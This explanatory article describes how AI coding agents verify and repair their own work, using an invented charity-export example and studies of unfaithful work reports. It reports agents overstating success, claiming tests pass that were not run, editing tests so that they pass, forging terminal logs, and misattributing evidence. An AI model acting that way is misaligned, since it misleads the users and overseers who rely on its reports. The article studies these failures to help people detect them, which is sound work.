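# AI agents that check and repair their own work

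## What it means for an agent to check its own work

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop. A person gives it a task in ordinary words. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before making its next request. The loop ends when the model decides the task is complete. Most research on self-checking concerns coding agents, which write and change software in this way.

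The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, manages how much of the earlier conversation the model still sees, and controls when the model runs again. As Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating a model and a harness together. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. At the end of a task, the agent usually also writes a work report, a short account of what it did and what it established. Both are separate from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights can finish with the message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

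Agents can now work for five or six hours from a single prompt, as in a demonstration that Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. People who hand over a task often read only the agent's report. An agent that later takes up the work in a fresh context (a new session, without the conversation that produced the work) also depends on such a report, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. One obvious remedy is to ask the agent to check its own work.

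### An invented example

In this invented example, a small charity keeps its donation records in a web application. A staff member asks a coding agent for a button that exports a year's donations to a spreadsheet, with a total at the bottom that leaves out refunds. The agent reads the existing code, writes an export function, and writes six tests for it. A test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The application already had 140 tests. The agent runs its six, and they all pass. It then slightly changes how the function rounds amounts and reports: "Added the yearly export. Refunds are left out of the total. All tests pass."

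The export code mishandles partial refunds. When the charity refunds a whole donation, the application marks it as refunded, but it stores a partial refund as a separate negative entry. The export skips the marked donations and ignores the negative entries, so a donor who gave 100 euros and got 40 back still counts for 100.

The agent reported "All tests pass," but it ran only six of the 146 tests, and it ran them before its last edit. This is an unfaithful claim, meaning a statement in a work report that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. It is also an overclaim, because it implies more work than the transcript shows. Even if all 146 tests would pass, the claim would still lack support. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a successful one wrongly.

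A week later the staff member opens a new session and asks the agent to audit both the report and the code.

### Five steps that can each fail

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term self-verification for an agent's own assessment of whether its solution satisfies the task. It distinguishes between starting a check, detecting an error, and repairing it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between the requested check, whether it reached its target in the code, its result, and the agent's claim to have finished. Together, these distinctions yield five steps: choosing what to check, carrying out the check, judging the result, repairing the defect, and reporting the work.

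Luo and colleagues give an example of a run in which all five go well. An agent has to write a script that waits for a database to become ready and then starts a program. The agent writes its own code to parse the database's address. Before finishing, it tries an address with an explicit port number and gets an error that no database named "db:5432" exists. It concludes that the script is treating the host and port as the database's name, switches to an existing database library, tests again that the script waits and then starts the program, and reports the change.

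The charity's audit could go wrong if the agent chooses the wrong thing to check. The agent might test the new export function directly while the button on the page still calls something else. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes real runs in which an internal routine passes the agent's own test but the live part of the application keeps its old behaviour. Or the agent might check only for general consistency, such as whether the rows of the spreadsheet add up to the printed total, which is a test the faulty export passes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, list both thin coverage and reliance on generic consistency checks among the ways agents approve wrong code.

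Even a well-chosen check can't verify a fix if it doesn't run. Gao describes an agent that edited Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and left an undefined name in a function that the test-running program also calls at start-up. The program crashed before it reached either of the two requested sets of tests, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao counts such a result as unknown, neither a pass nor a failure. The case also shows that tests can depend on the code being repaired.

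A check's verdict can be wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) observes that a check can target the right behaviour but contain the wrong expected result. In the charity's case, that would be a test with a partial refund of 40 euros and an expected total of 100. A check can also pass for an irrelevant reason. In another of Gao's Django cases, the command to "flush" output, which should send waiting text out at once, had no effect. One model's patch left that command broken and flushed after every write instead. The official test passed because it checked only whether any flush had happened. Luo and colleagues sort the possible verdicts by comparing them with the truth. A wrong solution gives either a detected error or a missed one, and a right solution gives either a correct pass or a false alarm. False alarms matter because they can lead an agent to "repair" something that worked.

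Suppose the agent finds the partial refunds. It might correct the total by changing a shared function that adds up donations. If the monthly summary uses the same function and already subtracts partial refunds, it will now subtract them twice. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. An agent can also make a bad repair by leaving the code unchanged and altering the test until it passes, which Hamdi and colleagues call test accommodation.

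The audit produces a second report, which can have the same faults as the first. The agent may edit the code after its final test run and still describe the final version as tested. It may also make a change and wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Yang and colleagues describe a case where a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did.

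### Self-directed and self-serving checks

A check is self-directed if the agent chooses what to inspect, how to inspect it, or when to stop. The instruction "Audit your work" leaves all three choices to the agent. Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop*, from a course for users, recommends a standing instruction to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to show the output. That instruction removes some of the agent's choice, though the agent still interprets the output.

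Calling a check self-serving here means only that the agent will use the result in its own later work. The usual case is keeping its notes, tests and reports accurate. For example, if "All tests pass" stays in the charity's project notes, the agent may rely on it in the next session.

A check can also be self-serving in the ordinary sense of being slanted in the checker's favour. Yang and colleagues mention SALMON, an AI assistant from earlier research that added claims to its answers that they were helpful or perfect. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite work in which language models acting as evaluators favoured their own output. They also argue that a checker's objective should not depend on the builder's success, because a checker rewarded for a clean result has the same incentive as the builder.

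### Intrinsic self-correction and external feedback

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The important difference is where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer using only its own judgement. Early results from this approach were mostly poor outside a few favourable tasks. External feedback comes from elsewhere, such as a test result, an error from the compiler (the program that translates code into runnable form), a web search, or a user's complaint. An agent that rereads the export function to judge whether it looks right is correcting intrinsically. If it runs the export on last year's records and compares the total with the accountant's figure, it has external feedback.

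Tests that the agent wrote itself are only partly independent of it. The computer runs the code, so a crash doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. But the model chose the expected value, so a pass is only as reliable as that value. Anthropic's course offers a partial solution for bug fixes. The agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug. A person confirms that the test fails for the expected reason, saves it, and only then asks for the fix, with the agent barred from editing the test. The person's check is important because the agent could misread the bug when it writes the test.

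External feedback also varies in how much information it gives the agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) distinguishes a bare message that verification failed from one that names the failing tests. Unlike the bare message, the name of a failing test gives the agent something to compare with its own account of what it built.

### Three meanings of "its own earlier defect"

When the staff member asks the agent to look for its own mistakes, "its own" can mean mistakes that the agent made earlier in the same session, that the same model made in another session, or that an earlier model made under the same product name or a different one. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a session as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent.

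Within one session, the model usually still has access to the conversation that led to the defect, though a harness may shorten it on a long task. The conversation helps the agent check its report because it contains the commands the agent ran, but it can make checking the code harder because it also contains the reasoning in which the agent assumed that every refund was a full one.

A new session drops that conversation but uses the same model. Sion and April point out that two copies of a model share training data and tendencies, so they may repeat each other's errors even in separate contexts. How fresh the context is also depends on what the harness carries over. If the model starts the new session by reading the old report, code and tests, it can adopt the old interpretation from them.

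A different model works from the same files but has different training. If the provider replaced the model during the week, the charity's agent is checking a previous model's work. It may well call that work its own, because the project notes describe it that way. A study of one of these three situations does not establish what happens in the other two.

### Why checking might be easier than producing, and when it is not

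The case for self-checking rests on an old intuition that recognising a good answer takes less work than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this intuition to the psychology of memory, where recognising a name is a different task from recalling it, and to computer science, where checking a proposed solution can take far less work than searching for one. The Game of 24, a puzzle that Kamoi and colleagues mention, is an example. The player must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24, which can take many attempts, but checking a combination takes a single calculation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) adds a more technical version of the idea for language models. Finding the response that a model rates as most probable is, in the worst case, a problem with no known efficient solution, while computing the probability of a given response is easy.

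*Mind the Gap* (2024) formalizes this intuition as the generation-verification gap. The gap is how much the expected quality of one model's answers rises when a second model's scores determine how much weight each answer gets. The same model can do both jobs, in which case a positive gap means that it can improve on its own output by judging it. This requires the model's answers to vary, because there is nothing to choose between if they are all the same.

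Much of an agent's work has this advantage. The agent can run a test, add up a column again, or check that a file exists. Answers that break into separate parts are also easier to check. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. But checking the names on the list will not reveal a missing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a model that listed words for something that serves as a basis for making copies and left out "pilot". Similarly, reviewing the charity's six tests would not reveal the missing seventh, about partial refunds.

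A harder problem arises when the checker shares the author's misunderstanding. In Sion and April's formal account, *S* is the specification, the written statement of what the software should do, and *Ŝ* is the builder's reading of it. The builder derives both the program and its tests from *Ŝ*, and works until the program passes. If *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program and tests can agree perfectly while both depart from *S*, even if nobody cheats. Software engineers have long advised programmers against testing their own programs, and Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which even separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. They add that even a builder who understands the specification tests only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change can break other behaviour without failing any test.

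The Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Qwen language models, goes further in *The Verification Horizon* and argues that the old asymmetry is reversing for coding agents. In its view, plausible programs have become easy to produce, but tests still only approximate what the person wanted, and people often cannot state everything they want until they see it go wrong. The argument is strongest when the request is vague. It applies less to simple mistakes, such as a misspelt name or a wrong sum, because running the program or redoing the arithmetic can expose them however the agent interpreted the request. In the charity's case, adding up the exported column again would only confirm the agent's total. To find the missing 40 euros, the agent has to look at how the application stores partial refunds, or ask somebody who knows.

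## How agents are given checks to run, and how they choose what to check

How the check is set up partly determines whether the charity's agent ever looks at how the application stores refunds. Developers have described several setups, which differ in what triggers the check, who picks its target, what evidence the checker may use, what it may change, and what makes it stop.

### A check required before "done"

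The simplest arrangement is the standing instruction from Anthropic's course that the agent run the project's tests before it reports a task complete. The engineer puts the tests behind a single command that returns an error code if any test fails, then lists that command with an example of healthy output in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. The course's sample file has one command to build the program, one to run the tests, and one to run a linter, a tool that flags code that breaks fixed rules. If any of the three fails, the agent goes back to work.

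Here the engineer chooses the target, and the evidence comes from tools rather than the model's opinion. The agent is allowed to change the code but not the tests. The model might not follow a written instruction to leave the tests alone, so Anthropic suggests a hook for organisations that want a guarantee. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a file edit, which it can block. For work on a program's appearance, the agent compares a screenshot with the intended design and adjusts the code, which normally takes two or three rounds.

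A required check examines the same things every time. It would have made the charity's agent run all 146 tests before claiming that they passed, but it would not have found the partial refunds, because none of the tests covered them.

### A critic that returns the work to its author

A critic can object to things that nobody wrote a test for. Google added one to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. When Jules finishes a patch (a set of proposed changes to the code), the critic reads the patch and its description in a single pass and makes an overall judgement. It flags what it considers wrong but leaves the revisions to Jules. The critic can then review the new version, and this repeats until it has nothing left to flag. The user sees the code only after that.

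This check runs when the patch is finished, and the critic chooses what to examine within the patch. The critic's first version could not run code or use other tools, though Google planned to add that, so its feedback was another model judgement rather than external feedback. Jules also wrote the description of the patch. If the charity's agent had described its patch as leaving out refunds, a critic might have confirmed that the code skips donations marked as refunded and raised no objection. The exchange ends when the critic has no objections, so a critic that misses a defect also ends it too early.

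In a related option from Anthropic's course, a second copy of the model does the final check in a fresh context. That copy can run the program, so it has better evidence than the first Jules critic had.

### Several reviewers

In *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, software developer Nolan Lawson describes using three tools to review a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code. A Claude agent, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor Bugbot each look for bugs and rank them as critical, high, medium or low. A main agent waits for all three to return before investigating itself, because Lawson found that it otherwise favoured the first result. It then does its own research to rule out false alarms and writes one report.

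The reviewers choose where to look, but Lawson's instructions define what counts as a bug, including slow database queries and web pages that people with disabilities can't use. An agent then fixes the critical and high-ranked bugs under Lawson's guidance, and the review repeats until none remain. Lawson leaves some bugs unfixed, for example when handling a rare case would take a hundred lines of new code. If a change has too many critical bugs, Lawson abandons it. Lawson reports almost no false alarms, but this is a personal impression from one developer's projects.

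Lawson asks all three tools the same question, but other developers give each reviewer a different one. Graham Wheeler, in a reply to Lawson's post, describes a tool whose reviewers take roles such as architect, test engineer and compliance manager. Another agent merges their findings, and the reviewers then go back and forth with a "fixer" agent until they all approve. A person then looks at the change. Wheeler says the tool works well but is slow and expensive.

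The engineer Dan Luu compares the two approaches in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). In Luu's experiments, asking several agents the same question reduced false alarms. Giving them different roles reduced false alarms more for the same time or money, and adding a "contrarian" role improved the results further. These are also one person's findings, but they fit the earlier point that two copies of a model tend to share blind spots. Asking each copy a different question is an easy way to make them check different things.

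### A loop that decides whether the agent has finished

Some harnesses add a second loop around the agent's own loop of tool calls. *The Coming Loop*, a 2026 essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes the pattern. An agent takes a task from a queue, works on it and stops. The harness then decides whether the task is finished. If not, it can send the agent another message, start a fresh session with different context, or pass the task to another machine.

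The agent's "I am done" now triggers a check instead of ending the work. The person who wrote the loop chooses the stopping condition, which might be a passing test, a speed measurement or another model's verdict. Ronacher says the result of the check need not be objective as long as it is useful enough to drive another attempt.

Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes such a loop in detail in *Harness engineering* (2026). Codex wrote all the code for an internal product that Lopopolo's team built, about a million lines in five months. For each change, Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments, and repeats this until every agent reviewer approves the change. People may review a change but don't have to.

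Codex has much more evidence than the first Jules critic had. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a web browser, take screenshots, and search the logs and performance measurements. This lets it measure whether it has met an instruction such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms". It also has much more freedom to make changes. Codex writes the tests, the review comments and the scripts that manage the project, and often merges its own changes into the main code. The OpenAI team relies on many reviewers, automatic rules about code structure, and quick corrections afterwards, rather than keeping the tests out of the agent's reach. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on tools built for this project and may not carry over to others.

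Ronacher has had little success with such loops for code that has to last. In Ronacher's experience, models respond to a failure by adding a local safeguard when it would be better to make the failure impossible. A loop adds more of these safeguards with each round, so the program can look sturdier while becoming harder to understand. Ronacher finds loops much more useful for translating a program into another language, trying ways to make it faster, or scanning it for security problems. These tasks either transform existing code or produce findings and experiments that nobody has to maintain.

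### Scheduled clean-up

The checks described so far start when an agent finishes something, but some defects appear later without any new mistake. A document that described the code correctly in March may be wrong in June because the code has changed. This matters more when agents do the work, since they rely on written files for what a human team might remember.

Lopopolo's team keeps its design documents, plans and list of known problems in the code repository, the project's shared store of files. Automatic checks confirm that these documents have the right structure and link to one another. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match how the code behaves and opens pull requests to correct them.

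The team has a similar process for poor code. Codex copies patterns that it finds in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They replaced this with written rules called "golden principles". For example, agents must use shared helper functions rather than write new ones for each purpose, and they must not guess at the structure of incoming data. On a regular schedule, background agents search for code that breaks the rules, update a document that grades each part of the product, and propose small repairs.

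These tasks run on a schedule, and the written rules narrow what the agent checks, although it still has to find the violations. The agents can read the whole repository but can change it only through pull requests. Each scan ends with proposed repairs, and the scans continue indefinitely. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute before they merge automatically. That may be enough time to check the replacement of a duplicate function, but it is very little time to decide whether a rewritten document is true. Lopopolo gives no figures for how often the clean-up agents introduce mistakes.

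A schedule can also leave the agent less choice. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes a short script at the database company Materialize that picks the next unit to scan and gives it to Claude in a fresh session. The units include every pull request marked as ready for review. The agent still chooses what to look for within a unit, but it can't skip a unit that looks uninteresting.

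Customer complaints can also trigger an agent's work. Luu built a process that starts from a support ticket, proposes a repair, and tries to extend the tests so that they would catch the same bug again. The customer effectively chooses what the agent works on, using information the agent didn't have.

### Choosing the target

All of these arrangements leave some choices to the model, and those choices are often poor. Luu reports that people who care about testing find the tests models write by default between worthless and marginally useful. Luu sees the same weakness in fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer written by a model often finds real bugs within minutes, but it leaves out basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. The models vary and combine inputs badly, and they improve only when the user gives detailed directions.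 Luu has tried having groups of agents improve the tests by themselves but has not made this work without outside feedback, such as occasional human advice or reports from real use.

A blog experiment from March 2026 suggests that models often fail to look for problems they know about. In *The Bug That Shipped*, a developer writing as KatanaLarp (2026) asked five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) to write code for ten common tasks, each with a well-known way of failing in real use. In the same session, each model then reviewed its own code in response to an open question like "any concerns?" KatanaLarp also asked a specific question about the failure. The article reports 3,000 trials in its main text but more than 3,700 in its note on methods.

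In the open reviews, the models were fairly reliable at finding faults visible in the code itself, such as wrong logic or missing error handling. They caught critical failures about 13% of the time when those failures depended on how the software would run in production. When KatanaLarp asked the specific question, they identified the failure every time.

One of the tasks was a scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times. The models' code worked when only one copy was running. Large services usually run several copies. Each copy would then start every job, so customers might get two emails or pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When KatanaLarp asked what would happen with two copies, all five explained the problem.

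Another task was a function that resends a request when a remote service fails, waiting longer after each attempt. If a thousand clients all wait the same amount of time between attempts, their requests arrive in waves and can overwhelm the service again. Adding a random delay solves this. Codex-5.3 noticed the problem in 63% of open reviews and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 4%, although Opus did best on a different problem, where it scored 99%. Results therefore varied widely between models and between problems around the average of 13%.

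The numbers are limited evidence because they come from one author's blog experiment, with ten problems that the author selected. The specific questions also gave away much of the answer. Asking what happens when two copies run already identifies the hard part, so the perfect score shows that the models had the knowledge but doesn't show that they could find the problem on their own. KatanaLarp doesn't report how often such questions made models see problems in sound code. It may also have been reasonable for the open reviews to leave out some failures, since nobody had told the models how large the service would be, and KatanaLarp concedes that a side project with ten users won't encounter them.

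The experiment also can't show whether the models missed the failure because the question was badly chosen or because they were lenient towards their own output, since every model reviewed its own code in the session that produced it. KatanaLarp argues that this session was the model's best chance to notice the failure, but it could equally have been a poor one, since the conversation still contained the assumptions behind the code. In one case, a model wrote a function that loaded an entire database table into memory, then praised it in review for handling the rows one at a time. The model had looked at the right lines but misdescribed them, which suggests that the question was not the only problem.

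A more careful study, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), avoids the problem of authorship by using other people's code. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about how it should work. Programmers call such a rule an invariant, and often nobody has written it down. In testing, an oracle is a way to tell that a result is wrong. A crash is an oracle that works for almost any program, but a logic bug usually doesn't cause one. The charity's export, for example, runs without an error but prints a wrong total.

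Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment. The researchers collected 21 known bugs from four established projects: the database SQLite, an image library, and two compression tools. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was repaired. In the blind condition, the model had only the code and had to work out which rule might be broken. In the informed condition, the researchers also told it the rule. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and it had found the bug if one of them produced different results in the faulty and repaired programs.

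The researchers compared four methods, with three runs for each bug, and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded.

| Method | Found with code only | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

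In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would make a program take each path. In the informed condition for symbolic execution, the model found the 13 bugs by reading the code, and the tool added little.

In code review, models found about half of the bugs without knowing the rule and nearly all of them when they knew it. Anthropic's researchers say that forming a hypothesis from the code alone remains a challenge. The result concerns how models choose what to check. It is not evidence for or against the idea that models are lenient towards their own work, because they had not written these projects. The score counted only the bugs found, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

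Newer models were better at choosing what to check. In blind code reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from models remembering the bugs. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found none, one and five, respectively. Memory therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, though nine bugs are too few to measure the rest precisely.

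### Ways to find a better question

One response is to make the model write down the rules before it looks for violations. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this for Python. The agent reads a module's code and documentation and infers properties that should always hold. For the charity's export, one such property might be that the total never exceeds the money the charity kept. The agent then writes a test that tries many generated inputs, looking for a counterexample. This makes the agent commit to a specific property, and running the test checks whether that property holds. The agent can still infer the wrong property, especially if the documentation contains the same mistake as the code.

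*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system that writes the inferred rules into the program as assertions, which are statements that report an error if they are false. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that come closer and closer to breaking a particular assertion. On two sets of security bugs, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other leading agents.

That result and Luu's preference for fuzzing over simply asking a model to find bugs may both seem to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which fuzzing found almost nothing. The lack of an oracle, a way to tell when the program has misbehaved, probably explains part of the difference. Without one, a fuzzer can produce the input that exposes a logic bug and still not register that anything went wrong. Luu and CODE-AUGUR both give the fuzzer rules whose violation signals a bug. But Anthropic's fuzzing method found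 only one bug even with the rule supplied, so the missing oracle can't fully explain the difference. The bugs and the tools also differed, so the figures don't establish which method is better in general.

Questions can also come from a project's past mistakes, so that every later check covers them. Lopopolo's team turns review comments and user-reported bugs into written guidance, and turns the guidance into an automatic rule when agents don't follow it. The wording of a request matters as well. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes how a prompt the company had been refining began to find serious security flaws that its existing tools and human reviewers had missed.

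KatanaLarp recommends asking "what breaks?" under specific conditions, and cites the programming handbook *Code Complete* for the advice to give each reviewer a point of view, such as the customer's. KatanaLarp recognises that a person who knows enough to ask about a problem would often have noticed it anyway. The most useful questions are therefore ones that somebody can write without already knowing about the defect.

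### From "check for consistency" to specific questions

Suppose the charity's staff member tells the agent, "Check your report for consistency." The report reads, "Added the yearly export. Refunds are left out of the total. All tests pass." The instruction doesn't specify what the report should be consistent with, and the three sentences don't contradict one another, so the agent could truthfully answer that the report is consistent.

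A better instruction tells the agent to work out, for each sentence, what somebody would observe if it were true. "All tests pass" describes a particular run of particular tests, so it needs a count and a time. "Added the yearly export" means a person who clicks the button gets the new file. "Refunds are left out" depends on what the application treats as a refund. The resulting list follows, with the answers the invented example would produce.

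| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many tests did the last test run include, and how many exist? | The transcript and the test files | 6 of 146 |
| Did the agent edit any code after that run? | The transcript | Yes, it changed the rounding |
| Does clicking the button produce the new file? | The running application | Yes |
| In what ways does the application store a refund? | Every place in the code that records one | Two: a mark on the donation, or a separate negative entry |
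| For each way, what does the export count for a donor who gave 100 euros and got some or all of it back? | A run of the export on invented donors | 0 after a full refund, but 100 after a refund of 40 |
| Does last year's total match the accountant's figure? | A run on last year's records | No, the export's total is too high |

The fourth question is the most useful, and the staff member could write it without knowing that partial refunds cause trouble, because it applies a general rule of listing every form in which the application stores each kind of thing the request mentions. The agent should answer by searching the code, because a list from memory may leave out the same case that the agent overlooked the first time. The fifth question then turns each item on that list into a test.

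Two of the answers need information from a person. The agent can calculate that the export counts 100 euros, but the staff member has to confirm that the right amount is 60. The accountant's figure is also external feedback, and it can reveal an error that none of the other questions cover, but not where the error is.

The staff member should also ask for an open review, because the models in KatanaLarp's experiment found many ordinary coding faults that way. The instruction should allow "unknown" as an answer to the listed questions. An agent without access to last year's records should report that it has not compared the total with the accountant's figure, and leave that check to somebody who has them.

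## Comparing a work report with the record of the work

Each claim in a work report has to be checked separately, because each depends on a different record. The charity's staff member can refute "All tests pass" from the transcript alone. "Refunds are left out of the total" is harder to check because the transcript contains nothing about partial refunds, so somebody has to study the code or try a partial refund.

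Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on the results of comparing work reports with the record of the work. They classified false and unsupported claims in real work reports, measured how common these claims are, and built a program to detect them.

### The steps of the check

The checker starts by splitting the report into claims, meaning statements that some record could support or contradict. One sentence may contain several. "I fixed the export and the tests pass" makes separate claims about what the agent changed, whether the export now works, and a test run. Yang and colleagues count repeated statements of the same claim once. They leave out general remarks about how a tool works unless the agent presents them as findings about the task.

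The checker then looks for the tool call, file or result that each claim depends on. For a claim that an agent changed the settings of a cloud service, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the old and new configuration and then reading the settings back from the service itself. The agent's notes and task lists are a poor substitute for such records because they are also reports. The same work describes an agent that resumed an earlier attempt, found a nearly completed task list and considered the job done, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing in the repository.

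Output that an agent pastes into its report is also weak evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding assistants, counts 53 incidents of forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. The checker should therefore take tool results from the transcript that the harness saved.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a strict version of this step. Its system, Sauron, grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. One model investigates and proposes claims, each of which must include the type of evidence and its exact location. Sauron rejects a claim if it can't retrieve anything from that location. Ordinary code checks claims about exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, Sauron makes a separate model call that includes only the claim and the cited passage, so that the investigator's earlier reasoning doesn't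 influence the verdict.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track a month's spending and update a savings report. The saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved during the task gives $1,832.48. The error is visible only to someone who compares the two.

The next step is to check whether the evidence concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim. Real evidence most easily misleads when one of these differs. A successful run of the charity's export function is evidence about the function, but the button might call something else. A test run before the last edit is evidence about an older version. A correct total for a fully refunded donation is evidence only about full refunds.

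Yang and colleagues call a claim in a work report faithful if the records support everything it covers. To call it unfaithful, the checker must point to a record that contradicts it or to a part of the claim that goes beyond the records. If the evidence is missing or can't settle the matter, the claim stays unresolved. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful. For example, "Added the yearly export" needs no test, because the new code is in the files.

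Finally, the agent has to correct the report or finish the work. It could run all 146 tests or replace "All tests pass" with an accurate account of the six it ran. Yang and colleagues warn against withdrawing too much of a report. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip (a small pop-up explanation) in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only the supporting code. A good correction identifies the button as unfinished and keeps the claim for the other places. Deleting the whole claim would hide the work the agent did finish.

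### What agents get wrong in their reports

The cases come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged conversations between coding agents and developers on public projects who chose to share their logs. Yang and colleagues looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the records and classified 339. They left another 56 unclassified because the records didn't show what had happened.

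| Category | Claims | Question for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Which required result do the records establish, and under which conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | What number, action or check result does the record contain? |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | What evidence rules out the other possible causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Does the evidence belong to the object and version named in the claim? |

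The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Misreported observations are often the easiest errors to check. In one case, a project had six files describing pending tasks, and an agent added four more. It then reported that pending tasks had risen from six to fourteen, but the directory listing showed ten. The agent had created and saved the files correctly, so a recount was enough to find the error.

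Another agent discarded output that somebody would have needed to check its report. It ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". One line remained, showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error.

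In the cases of misattributed evidence, the agent did real work but credited it to the wrong thing. One agent wrote a fix for a project's release process, uploaded it to the branch (a separate line of development) that a pull request had come from, and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". But somebody had merged the pull request into the main code more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not contain it.

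An agent made a similar error with a live service. After uploading a fix, it reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its result listed an older version of the code. The old program was still running, and the new one had not started.

More than two thirds of the classified claims overstated success. In one case, a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent combined the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The pull request drew its code from the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the repository, but the agent had uploaded the changes to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts with the main code. The test results were accurate, but they did not show whether the changes had reached the right repository.

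The most common fault in overstated claims, found in 110 of the 235, is that a required part of the work is missing. For example, an agent replaced a text field with a dropdown menu in one form and reported that all changes were in place, but the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text fields.

In another 71 claims, the agent said the code would work under a condition it didn't handle. One agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page set a limit of 100 in each request, so the new default had no effect. The charity's claim about refunds has the same fault, since it is true only for full refunds, not partial ones.

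In the remaining kind of overstatement, found in 56 claims, an agent treats an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing works. One agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested it with a simulated version of the program it had to connect to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in OpenCode.

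Identifying a faulty technical explanation takes a different kind of evidence, because a record of what happened often doesn't show the cause. Yang and colleagues describe a desktop application that passed audio through a chain of processing components but played no sound. An assessment that the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component caused the silence by producing a stream without audio data, although it had made no observation that isolated the component.

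The agent then wrote a replacement that compiled, which showed only that the new code was valid. Bypassing the larger chain later worked, but a fault in another part of it would explain that equally well. To support the original claim, the agent would have needed a test that changed only the suspected component. A developer who accepts the wrong cause may next try to repair a component that works.

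In most of these cases, the agents had made real edits and run real checks. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent did any testing would therefore approve many of the false claims.

### How common unfaithful reports are

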